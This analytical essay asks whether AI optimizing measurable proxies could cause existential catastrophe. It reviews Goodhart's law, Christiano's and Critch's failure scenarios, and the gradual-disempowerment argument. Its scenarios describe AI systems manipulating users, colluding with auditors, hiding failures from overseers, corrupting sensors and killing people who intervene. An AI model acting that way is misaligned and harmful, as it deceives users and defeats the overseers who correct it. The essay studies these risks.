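# Could AI that optimizes measurable proxies, without deceptive intent, cause an existential catastrophe?

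## Proxies, Goodhart's law and existential catastrophe

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and try to improve because the thing they care about is too hard to measure. Schools use exam scores this way, governments use GDP, and AI companies use clicks, approval ratings and automated test results. AI safety researchers have long worried that AI systems could become very good at raising such numbers while the things people care about get worse. The question is whether this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, even if no AI system tries to deceive the people in charge of it.

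In the more familiar accounts of AI catastrophe, a system has aims of its own and hides them until people can no longer stop it. The accounts discussed here have no such system, at least at the start. In a well-known version by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, society gradually loses control of its own direction because AI pursues what people can measure. All such accounts face two doubts. One is how much optimization the catastrophe would take, and whether the AI systems that people actually use supply that much. The other is whether the story can reach an existential ending without reintroducing influence-seeking, meaning systems that act to gain or keep resources, control or freedom from correction.

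### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Suppose a school wants its pupils to be educated. Education is its true goal, meaning what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The school can't measure education directly, so it sets exams and works to raise the scores. This is reasonable, and even Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* grants that proxies let people make decisions when the true values are too complicated to measure. For a while the effort probably improves both scores and education, since pupils who learn more algebra answer more algebra questions. Once the easy gains run out, teachers drop music, stop answering questions that won't come up in the exam, and drill past papers, so scores keep rising while education gets worse.

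Over-optimization means continuing to optimize past that turn, when the proxy still rises but the true goal has started to fall. Neth describes the same curve in a university department that maximizes its publication count. Research improves at first, but eventually researchers flood the journals with variations of the same paper. Because their time and effort are limited, putting more into the measured goal takes some away from unmeasured ones. A process's optimization pressure is how far it moves outcomes from what would have happened without it, toward higher proxy scores. A head teacher applies a little by mentioning the exams at assembly, and a lot more by tying salaries to the results.

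The general tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. It describes a regulator (whoever is doing the steering) who cares about a goal G, can see only a metric M, and accepts any state of the world that pushes M above some threshold.

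In the regressional variant, the measure M is the goal G plus noise, so anyone who selects for high M also selects for errors in its favor. Pupils with the top exam scores know more than average, but they were also luckier than average on the day. Suppose knowledge and luck are independent, both follow a bell curve, and each accounts for half the variance in scores. Then a pupil who scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points above it in knowledge.

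In the extremal variant, the relationship between a proxy and the goal holds under ordinary conditions but breaks down at extreme values of the proxy. A taste for sugar guided people toward good nutrition while sugar was scarce, but stopped doing so once it became plentiful. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens either because the rule people learned was an approximation that worked only under ordinary conditions, or because the world works differently at extreme values.

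The causal variant arises when the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades changes the proxy without teaching them anything.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's exploits the metric. The standard example, which may be a legend, comes from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

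The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes this grouping, arguing that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law at all. An imperfect measure was imperfect before anyone selected on it, and it may be no less accurate at the top of the range than in the middle. In the exam example, choosing higher scorers still means choosing pupils who know more, but by a smaller margin than the scores suggest. Well-behaved error of this kind makes results disappointing without making them worse by the true goal, so an explanation of catastrophe needs one of the other mechanisms or less well-behaved error.

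Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats the regressional, extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law as mistakes that an optimizer can make with nobody working against it. Manheim is fairly hopeful about regressional and extremal failures because people know how to be cautious about them, by limiting the optimization, continuing to adjust the metric, and checking externally before moving into unfamiliar territory. Causal mistakes are harder to handle because working out causes and effects in a complicated system takes a great deal of data and computation, and the damage may appear only after a long delay. The example given is China's campaign to kill the birds that ate its crops, which overlooked that the birds also ate pests. Manheim expects AI systems to make causal errors mainly after deployment, because in tests people have usually chosen the available actions with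 the causes already in mind.

### What counts as non-adversarial

Non-adversarial proxy failure is harm from optimizing a proxy where no system intends to deceive its overseers or gain power over them. Overseers are the people who can inspect an AI system, change it or switch it off. Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial failure more broadly, requiring only an agent with different goals. They would class altering the grades as a causal failure if the teacher is the regulator, but as an adversarial one if the teacher is an agent working under somebody else's metric. Here, a case is adversarial only if there is also intent, which is hard to identify because a misleading output looks much the same whatever produced it.

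Some misleading outputs are plain errors. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, give the example of a language model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real references. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a machine that cannot have intentions. One coin flip determines whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and another determines whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Weighting the coins would make that announcement more common, but the machine still would not be choosing concealment for its effect on anyone.

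Planned deception differs from optimizing a proxy without intending to deceive. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for cases where a system misrepresents information it has, intending both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. An AI trader would meet that standard if it worked out that its manager would punish an insider trade and worded its report to hide the trade.

Training can select misleading behaviour because it scores well, and such behaviour falls between planned deception and plain error. The training process strengthens whatever outputs are rewarded. If some of those outputs are misleading, the system will keep producing them reliably in the situations where they were rewarded, and it need not have anything that amounts to an aim of misleading people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent.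 A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward in training. It has intent only if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since the system may have had too little data or training to find it.

In practice, it is hard to tell planning from a habit selected by training, or either from plain error. Shkolnikov proposes comparing a model's false denial of an insider trade, which protects its gains, with a false confession to one, which brings no advantage. If the model favours only the false denial, the advantage is probably contributing to its preference, and plain error becomes a poor explanation. But a habit selected by training would also appear only where it brings an advantage, so the comparison can't distinguish planning from selection. Carroll and colleagues point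 to another kind of test, in which researchers change how the system's actions affect a person and check whether the system adapts to keep its influence. A system that adapts without further training seems to be planning, while one that repeats its old behaviour until it is retrained has more likely learned a habit. Carroll and colleagues add that researchers have no consensus on how to measure intent.

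A hard case for the definition is a recommender, the software that picks what each user of a video site sees next. Suppose its engineers reward it for watch time, and it learns by trial and error to show a series in which a teaser promises an answer in the next episode, which contains another teaser instead. Users believe the promise and keep watching. Watch time rises, training strengthens the pattern, and the system is soon doing this to millions of people. The recommender has caused them to hold false beliefs, and it scores better because they hold them.

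This counts as non-adversarial here because the recommender has no aim concerning its overseers. The engineers may well be misled too, if they mistake rising watch time for satisfaction, but nothing selected the pattern for its effect on them. The same would be true of a recommender that planned further ahead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training over long horizons gives recommenders a direct incentive to shift users' preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses the related term "user tampering" for a recommender that strategically manipulates users' opinions to keep them engaged over the long run. Both behaviors are non-adversarial as long as the users are not also the overseers. A recommender would be adversarial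 if it behaved differently in front of auditors because it expected them to intervene.

Experiments have already produced something like the misleading behaviour that training selects for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on simulated user feedback developed harmful behaviour that targeted particular users. It also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things came from some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. That pattern is only suggestive, because a few incidents on a few platforms can't establish what caused them.

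Many people would draw the line elsewhere. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues define AI deception by its effects, regardless of intent. They count a false signal as deception if the system produces it more often when doing so benefits the system, if it recurs in similar contexts, and if it measurably changes what people believe and do to the system's benefit. The teaser trick meets all three conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant's category could also include it, since the site in effect rewards watch time. Drawing the line at overseers is useful in practice because people's ability to repair a bad proxy depends heavily on whether the system works against the repair, and a recommender with no aim concerning its engineers won't resist when they change its reward. The drawback is that "non-adversarial" covers some conduct that an ordinary user would call lying.

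### Existential catastrophe without extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by the outcome they lock in. These outcomes include human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilization, and the survival of civilization in a terrible form that it cannot leave. An outcome is locked in when people can no longer reverse it, even if most of them want to.

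Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would be too narrow. If a totalitarian regime used advanced technology to control the whole world permanently, and most future people lived badly under it, the loss could be about as great as from an early extinction. Greaves considers several definitions of existential catastrophe, and a leading candidate defines it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but Greaves thinks 90 percent would do and 50 percent would also be reasonable.

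Permanent loss of control fits this pattern. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an extract from his book, Ord observes that humanity can choose its own future and chimpanzees can't. Chimpanzees still exist, but what happens to them depends on what others decide. Disempowerment would put people in a similar position, unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and if it were permanent, they could not recover from whatever went wrong afterwards. Ord's fictional example is *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people so thoroughly that people have almost nothing left to do. Loss of control is still not a catastrophe by definition, because a good future could in principle follow from it, and philosophers disagree about outcomes in which people are comfortable but powerless.

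An existential catastrophe can also happen without people noticing. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world. A resistance movement organizes, and people rationally hope to overthrow the regime, but AI technology has made it permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Greaves is inclined to date the catastrophe to the takeover and to treat any later discovery as only evidence of it. If most of what people know about how things are going comes from measures that have stopped working, proxy failure could cause a catastrophe that nobody, not even an inner circle, recognizes at the time.

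Showing that optimizing proxies could cause an existential catastrophe takes much more argument than showing that optimizing a proxy did harm. Harm requires only that a proxy and the true goal diverge somewhere, as they do at the school and on the video site. A catastrophe, in the usual sense of serious damage to human well-being across the world, also requires scale. People would have to delegate a great many decisions to AI systems, and the failures would have to accumulate instead of staying local or cancelling out. For the catastrophe to be existential, the damage would also have to be permanent and eliminate most of humanity's potential. By this standard, Ord excludes even a new dark age, terrible though it would be.

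In terms of probability:

P(existential) = P(harm) × P(catastrophic, given harm) × P(existential, given catastrophic)

There is plenty of evidence for the first factor, but it has little bearing on the other two. People often notice when an ordinary proxy has failed, and they change the proxy, the system or its use. Parents complain about the drilling, universities find that the new students can't write, and the school cuts back. Anyone arguing that proxy failures could cause an existential catastrophe has to explain why such correction wouldn't happen or would come too late. The three factors are not independent, though. People rely on measures to correct failures, and AI systems could optimize those measures too, including reported safety. If a harmful failure also distorts the figures people use to detect trouble, it becomes harder to correct.

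## A society steered by what can be measured

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of how correction could fail across a whole society. It describes a loss of control that is gradual throughout, whereas Part II, which is about AI systems that seek influence, ends in a sudden breakdown.

Christiano gives law enforcement as one example. Suppose a city wants less crime. It can't observe all crime, so it counts reported crimes and complaints about the police, and surveys residents on whether they feel safe.

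### From measurable goals to loss of control

The argument begins with trial and error. A police chief who wants fewer complaints can try something different in each district, count the complaints after a month, and keep whatever worked, without knowing why it worked. This method is poorly suited to preventing crime, because a burglary that never happened leaves no record and a youth program might take ten years to show an effect. The chief needs some understanding of what causes crime to interpret the data. Christiano draws the same contrast between persuading Bob to vote for Alice, which anyone can learn to do by experiment, and helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

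Institutions already favor goals that are easy to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this preference, because it can try a huge number of strategies, or model how people behave and search for the actions that produce the desired number. Suppose a police department chooses tactics by how much they reduce burglary reports. One tactic prevents 50 burglaries a month, which reduces reports by 50. Another prevents none, but it puts a long questionnaire in front of the reporting form, and 80 victims a month give up. The questionnaire scores better. A chief who tries ten tactics may never find it, but a system that tries ten thousand probably will, along with others that no officer would have thought of.

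Christiano expects people to try to use this power by building proxies for what they care about, and he expects the proxies to work for a while before they stop serving their purposes. In his scenario, police forces that drive down complaints and raise the reported sense of security end up creating a false sense of security, hiding their failures, and coercing and manipulating citizens. Companies that pursue profit eventually get most of it from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want to do some good with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who mislead them into thinking they have had an impact. Laws that politicians optimize to look effective end up weakening voters' ability to see problems, which is especially damaging because voters are supposed to notice when the other proxies fail.

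At first, people notice the problem. A newspaper finds the questionnaire, and the city council bans it and commissions a survey that asks residents whether they have been victims of crime. The survey is harder to game than the complaint count, and policing improves. But the system now optimizes the survey, and the council has to find its next trick, which is harder to recognize. Eventually the councillors can't do this work themselves, so they buy an AI auditor. They test several and keep the one with the best results, perhaps the one whose reports they find most convincing. The process meant to correct the system then also optimizes something easy to measure. Christiano adds that large reforms will eventually face opposition from the combined effect of millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal.

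In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives some reasons why the world might become too complicated for people to follow. AI systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and they think quickly and are very numerous. People who deploy AI systems today often have to understand them quite well, but they may automate deployment too.

Part I has no clear moment of failure. Christiano imagines that many people vaguely sense something has gone wrong and back reforms that mostly fail to fix the problem. A state that does slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided, partly because people are in fact getting richer and partly because the trouble resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. In the city, reported crime is at a record low while some residents insist that the streets are getting worse. The council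 can't tell who is right, because the system has been optimizing every measure the council would use to find out. In this outcome, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people gradually lose all real influence over where society is heading.

Christiano has rejected many early readers' view that Part I is about narrow tools, such as the video recommender that rewards teasers. The systems in Part I understand the world in detail and know what they are doing. People are the ones working by trial and error, because they pick systems by their results without understanding them. The systems' understanding makes it less clear that the story is non-adversarial. Part I allows for a policing system that hides its failures merely because training rewarded that habit, but also for one that hides them from the council on purpose, as a system with so much understanding might well do.

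### A society that keeps fixing its proxies

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines the kind of failure described in Part I happening without carelessness, in a society that finds its problems and fixes them well. Outer alignment is the task of giving an AI system an objective that matches what people want. Developers in the story fail at this, and their systems faithfully pursue the flawed objectives. Christiano didn't offer the story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than Christiano expects, and Christiano put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

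AI systems come to run factories, investment funds and armies, and people can no longer evaluate the decisions, only the results. In one early scandal, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report strong quarterly revenue that it never earned. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything look fine. The fixes are easy. Developers impose a large penalty when a fraud comes to light, even much later, and they check reports against satellites and other independent sources. The systems learn to treat early figures as clues to the real objective, which also requires that nothing look suspicious next year.

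In this story, law enforcement faces drones that steal, kidnap and extort, and that nobody can trace to an owner. Governments respond with more cameras, elaborate record-keeping, and rules that make somebody liable for each attack. These measures work, and cities really are safe. But AI systems built and now maintain the cameras and record-keeping, and residents know only that nobody is reporting any trouble. An absence of reported trouble is a far better proxy for safety than a complaint count, but it remains reliable only as long as no system can corrupt all the reports at once.

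Meanwhile, people lose the ability to check. Some auditors never find anything wrong, and more skeptical ones always find a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. No country wants to shut the machinery down alone, because it would become militarily irrelevant. Finally, the systems for detecting problems fail, but the records still look perfect. Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize data centers, and stop or kill the people who try to intervene, until everyone is dead or powerless.

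One reader asked why no inspection system would expose the plot for a reward. Christiano answered that if people could understand such a warning, developers would train systems to give it. The catastrophe therefore requires plans that people would not recognize as bad even after hearing all the catches explained. Christiano lists this as one way the story is more pessimistic than the default.

Much also depends on how fast the transition happens. Christiano's story centers on a period of about three years between a somewhat strange world and runaway progress. He thinks a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. In Part I, speed matters less than whether people can agree that anything is wrong. The 2021 ending also falls outside non-adversarial proxy failure as defined here, because systems that corrupt sensors and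 kill people who interfere are working against their overseers, even if their only goal is a clean record.

### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, emphasized competition among AI systems and the companies that use them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) opens with a story called the Production Web. In the story, technology firms sell software that analyzes a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it start to fall behind.

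The most automated companies make deals faster than the rest and increasingly deal with one another. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Each company aims roughly to maximize production in its industry, though its actual objectives are a large, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned early on for productive business practices. People get large quantities of very cheap goods, but even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it.

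By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer need to keep people happy, so less and less of what they do benefits anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

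Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and it ends the same way each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach its result regardless of who carries out each step. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others carry on and the stray catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Something similar could happen in policing if cities competed for residents and investment on their crime figures. A chief who refused to suppress complaints would lose the job to someone willing to suppress them, and replacing the software in one city would change little.

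The law doesn't stop the Production Web either. Regulators struggle to follow companies that have stopped using ordinary money. Under the consumer welfare standard that guides antitrust policy, the test is whether consumers are worse off, which is hard to show when everything is so cheap. In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones have to relax their rules or become less important. Critch therefore recommends easing the competitive pressure as well as improving the individual systems.

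Christiano and others objected that competition doesn't explain the ending. A company that faithfully served its shareholders would compete just as hard and then spend the proceeds on whatever the shareholders wanted. If oxygen were running out, its managers would work as hard to secure oxygen as they do to secure electricity. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition wears it down. An automated chief executive that keeps checking in with the board follows the board's wishes closely but acts slowly. Each board cuts back on the check-ins because its rivals are doing so, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Critch's arithmetic for why small imperfections matter is this:

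1^1,000,000 = 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^−44

The second number is so small because the calculation multiplies the losses and assumes that nothing makes up for them. Christiano's objection raises the question of whether anything would, so the calculation can't be used to answer it. The exchange does make the story more specific, since the story depends on boards failing to reach an agreement that would benefit them all.

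### Early doubts about Part I

Some readers doubted that Part I was likely enough to worry about. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post from December 2019, argued that people tend to apply a new method too widely, but soon find out where it fails and stop, usually without causing large-scale harm. The post compared machine learning with an earlier breakthrough in optimization, the simplex algorithm, which the mathematician George Dantzig invented in the late 1940s. The algorithm efficiently finds the best solution to a large class of problems with constraints. Dantzig later used it to plan a diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense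 diet.

This is a good description of how people treat tools that give advice. Dantzig could ignore the computer, and 500 gallons of vinegar is obviously a mistake. But Part I is about systems that act with some autonomy and produce results that look good, like a falling crime rate. One reader who replied to the post thought the argument applied only once AI was responsible for more than about 90 percent of the economy, and there isn't much precedent for that.

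The post also observed that Part I didn't seem to be happening yet, although machine learning was already in wide use. That observation was fair, but it was weak evidence in 2019, when AI did very little of society's work. Another objection was that measurability might be the wrong focus, since the deep learning of the time was also poor at causal reasoning and needed enormous datasets. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure but yields at most a few hundred data points, too few to train on. A reader answered that AI would probably overcome those other weaknesses. If so, the gap between what people measure and what they mean is the most likely to remain, because a more capable system can still pursue the wrong thing.

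A critic writing in 2021 asked how law-enforcement AI would stop surveys and studies from revealing its failures. To do that for years, against people who were trying to find out, it would need planning and reasoning about as general as a person's. The critic doubted that developers would have to give such a capable system crude numerical targets, since they could train it to follow instructions. The critic also pointed out that people can judge a system by different feedback from what they trained it on. Training requires so much feedback that developers can spend little on each piece, but they could spend thousands of times more on a check of the finished system. The city could train its system on monthly complaints and then check it with a careful annual study of crime, which the system wouldn't have learned to game because it had never trained on it.

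That proposal is probably the most practical of the early objections. Christiano replied that developers will keep looking for systems that also do well on the expensive check, so they will end up selecting for that too. A system that has learned to look good over a month may also have learned to look good over a year. Christiano granted that it is an open empirical question which lesson a system would take from training.

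The same critic doubted that institutions would face enough pressure to go this far. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, and voters barely scrutinize the laws their politicians pass, so most institutions seem too sluggish to over-optimize anything. Millions of systems with different simple goals might also largely cancel one another out. Christiano answered that competition doesn't have to intensify. If AI makes measurable goals easier to achieve than others, the organizations that pursue them will do better and control a growing share of resources. Measurable goals could gain ground this way, but that is no reason to think they would all push in the same harmful direction. Christiano's median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

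### Six shared premises

The three stories end differently, but each leads to an existential catastrophe only if the same six premises hold. In the table, a premise is "argued" if the author gives any reason to believe it, however brief, and "assumed" if the author relies on it without giving a reason.

| Premise | *What failure looks like*, Part I | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Production Web |
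|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The proxy and the true goal diverge. | Argued | Argued | Mostly assumed |
| 2. Optimization is strong enough to reach the divergence. | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| 3. People delegate decisions to AI at scale. | Mostly assumed | Argued | Argued |
| 4. Correction fails. | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| 5. The result is permanent. | Assumed | Partly argued | Argued |
| 6. The result is bad enough to be existential. | Assumed | Argued | Argued |

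All six premises have to be true. If each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be about 26 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be under 2 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much a single weak premise would matter.

Both authors focus mostly on why correction fails, and they give several reasons: repairs turn into new proxies, people's understanding can't keep up, anyone who slows down loses to competitors, and the harm is hard to prove. They also discuss delegation, arguing mainly that companies and countries that hold back will fall behind.

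Christiano and Critch do little to show that the optimization would be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Christiano expects reasoning developed through trial and error to outcompete human reasoning, and Critch's Production Web scenario begins with a breakthrough in planning software. Neither estimates how much optimization it would take to get from a discouraging questionnaire to a police force that controls what citizens believe, and it could take a great deal.

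Part I also gives little argument that the outcome would be permanent or severe. It ends with human values as one weak force among many as civilization spreads through the stars, but gives little reason why people couldn't regain control before then. Christiano has since said that the problem would become locked in mainly through influence-seeking. In the 2021 story, the machines make the outcome permanent by killing or disempowering everyone who might reverse it. Extinction in the Production Web would be both permanent and severe, but it requires companies whose objectives leave people out altogether, and Critch's story mostly assumes those objectives.

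## How institutions could stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain how institutions that serve people tolerably well today could come to leave them out, which Critch's story mostly assumes. Its central idea is that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without human labor and thought. Companies have to offer enough to attract workers, governments need productive taxpayers, and a song spreads only if people enjoy singing it. This dependence protects people, though nobody designed it to, and replacing them with AI would remove it.

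If the city in Christiano's policing example gets most of its budget from taxes on residents' wages and homes, it loses money when crime drives residents away, so even a cynical council has a reason to want good policing. If automated factories and data centers instead pay 95 percent of the budget, a burglary in a residential street costs the city almost nothing. The police software may do exactly what the council asks, but over the years the council asks for more patrols around the data centers and fewer around the houses. Without anyone gaming a measure, the city's revenue stopped being a fair proxy for how well residents were doing once they no longer supplied most of the money.

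This is closest to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy tracks the goal only under ordinary conditions. Here, the ordinary condition is that human work is necessary, which is easy to overlook because every large society so far has depended on it.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, are fairly well aligned with people today, meaning that they broadly reward and produce outcomes that people want.
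2. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems depend on their labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
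6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, and permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth claim is the familiar worry that AI will optimize a bad proxy more strongly. If a news site already earns more from angry readers than from informed ones, AI will help it make readers angrier. The second and third claims add that a proxy can diverge from the true goal even if nobody optimizes it any harder, because the people who kept the two aligned have left. Christiano's account doesn't include this possibility.

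The first claim gets little support. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a self-described newcomer to AI safety, objects that Kulveit and colleagues never explain how they decided that today's institutions are fairly aligned. The post cites the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organized interests. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they consider existing systems partly aligned in a way that AI threatens, not necessarily just. That weaker claim is enough to start the argument. But if governments often ignored majorities while they still needed their labor, then that need protects people less than the argument supposes, and losing it would make less difference.

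### The economy

People influence an economy as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues use figures that put pay for human labor at about 60 percent of US GDP and consumer spending at about 70 percent. (The two overlap because the same GDP can be counted as income or as spending.) Workers can strike, quit, or refuse to do something they think is wrong. Customers decide which products make money.

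If AI does a job more cheaply than people, companies that adopt it gain and companies that refuse lose business. Wages then make up less of the economy's income, households account for less of its spending, and companies have less reason to make what households want. A washing machine factory might do better by making cooling equipment for data centers, even if none of its managers dislike people. This change could begin before AI works alone, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants.

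Economists have modeled part of this. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can eventually do all the work people do, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as literature or hospitality, which doesn't. AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside. An hour of a person's work is then worth at most the computing power it would take to replace it, which puts a ceiling on labor's share of income:

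labor's share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute here means the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work. If that is 100 units, labor's share can be at most 50 percent when machines also supply 100 units, and at most 1 percent when they supply 9,900. Wages need not fall as this happens, because each worker still saves the same amount of computing power. In Restrepo's model, average wages even end up higher than they were before AI could do everything, so people could be well paid even when the economy has almost no need for them.

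*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) considers whether physical work could be an exception. Walking and handling objects come easily to people but can take far more computing than mathematics. If no amount of computing could automate some essential physical job, labor would keep a fixed share of income. In Bara's numerical example, labor's share falls from 100 to 50 percent after about 11.5 years, when machines take over the cognitive work, and stays there for about 80 years. It then falls to zero, because the physical work in the example takes a very large but finite amount of computing to automate. An infinite requirement seems hard to defend, since human bodies do this work with modest resources.

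A different exception comes from people's tastes. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) considers goods, such as concerts, that people value because other people provide them. It uses this formula for a consumer's satisfaction, where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods matter up to ten times as much here, but people eventually have plenty of them. If L stays at 1 and each good's price reflects what people would pay for a little more of it, human-made goods take about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, about 52 percent when K is 5 and about 99 percent when K is 10. So even a mild taste for human work could keep labor's share high. Forethought still expects that share to fall toward zero. A concert takes up an evening that people could spend on something machines do better,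 and demand for some uses of machines, such as military competition, may never run out.

Even if Forethought's exception held, it would preserve workers' income better than their bargaining power. Musicians can cancel concerts by striking, but they can't cut off electricity as power-station workers can. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about this power to withhold essential work.

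The models also fall well short of showing that people as a whole would lose power. The income that workers lose goes to the owners of computing power, who are people, at least at first. A falling labor share therefore shows power moving from many people to fewer, and the argument needs another step to show that no people would hold it. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which AI eliminates skilled jobs, demand for mass-produced goods falls, and the owners of the technology suffer too. Owners who sell consumer goods such as washing machines may therefore have a reason to keep the public solvent, but this reason doesn't apply to owners who sell cooling equipment to data centers.

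### Culture

Culture in this argument means the ideas, stories, habits and norms that people learn from one another. It changes by a kind of selection, since people repeat some things and drop others. So far people have done all the inventing and repeating. This limits how harmful a culture can become, because a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to lose believers. The limit is loose, and harmful habits such as smoking cigarettes have still spread widely.

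AI could loosen it further by writing the stories, recommending them and keeping people company. *Position*, the version of the argument that Kulveit and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML, lists artistic creation and companionship among the roles in which machines could displace people. Suppose a company tunes a companion app to maximize the hours users spend talking to it. A human friend gets tired, disagrees and sometimes needs help. The app is always available and always seems interested, so users spend fewer evenings with other people and pick up fewer habits and opinions from them. The company's proxy, hours of conversation, used to be a reasonable sign of a good friendship because both friends were giving up their own time.

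The cultural mechanism is the hardest of the three to test. There is no agreed measure of whether a culture serves its members, and complaints about new media are weak evidence because every generation has made them. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of how cultural selection could change, but they have no indicator for culture comparable to labor's share of GDP.

### States

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its people for these things to a rentier state, one that lives on income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers can pay the police without taxing the public much, so they have less reason to give the public a say. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

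The comparison is useful but has exceptions. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its democracy was firmly established before it found oil. This suggests institutions can outlast the state's dependence on its citizens that helped create them, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything except the oil money, so it can't show what would happen if the state didn't need them at all.

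Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. After the industrial revolution, advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of revolution. With capable AI and humanoid robots, production and military strength would no longer depend on population size. Elites would then have a motive to undo reforms such as public education, and no motive to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but bad enough to worry about. Unlike in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a human elite would still be in charge.

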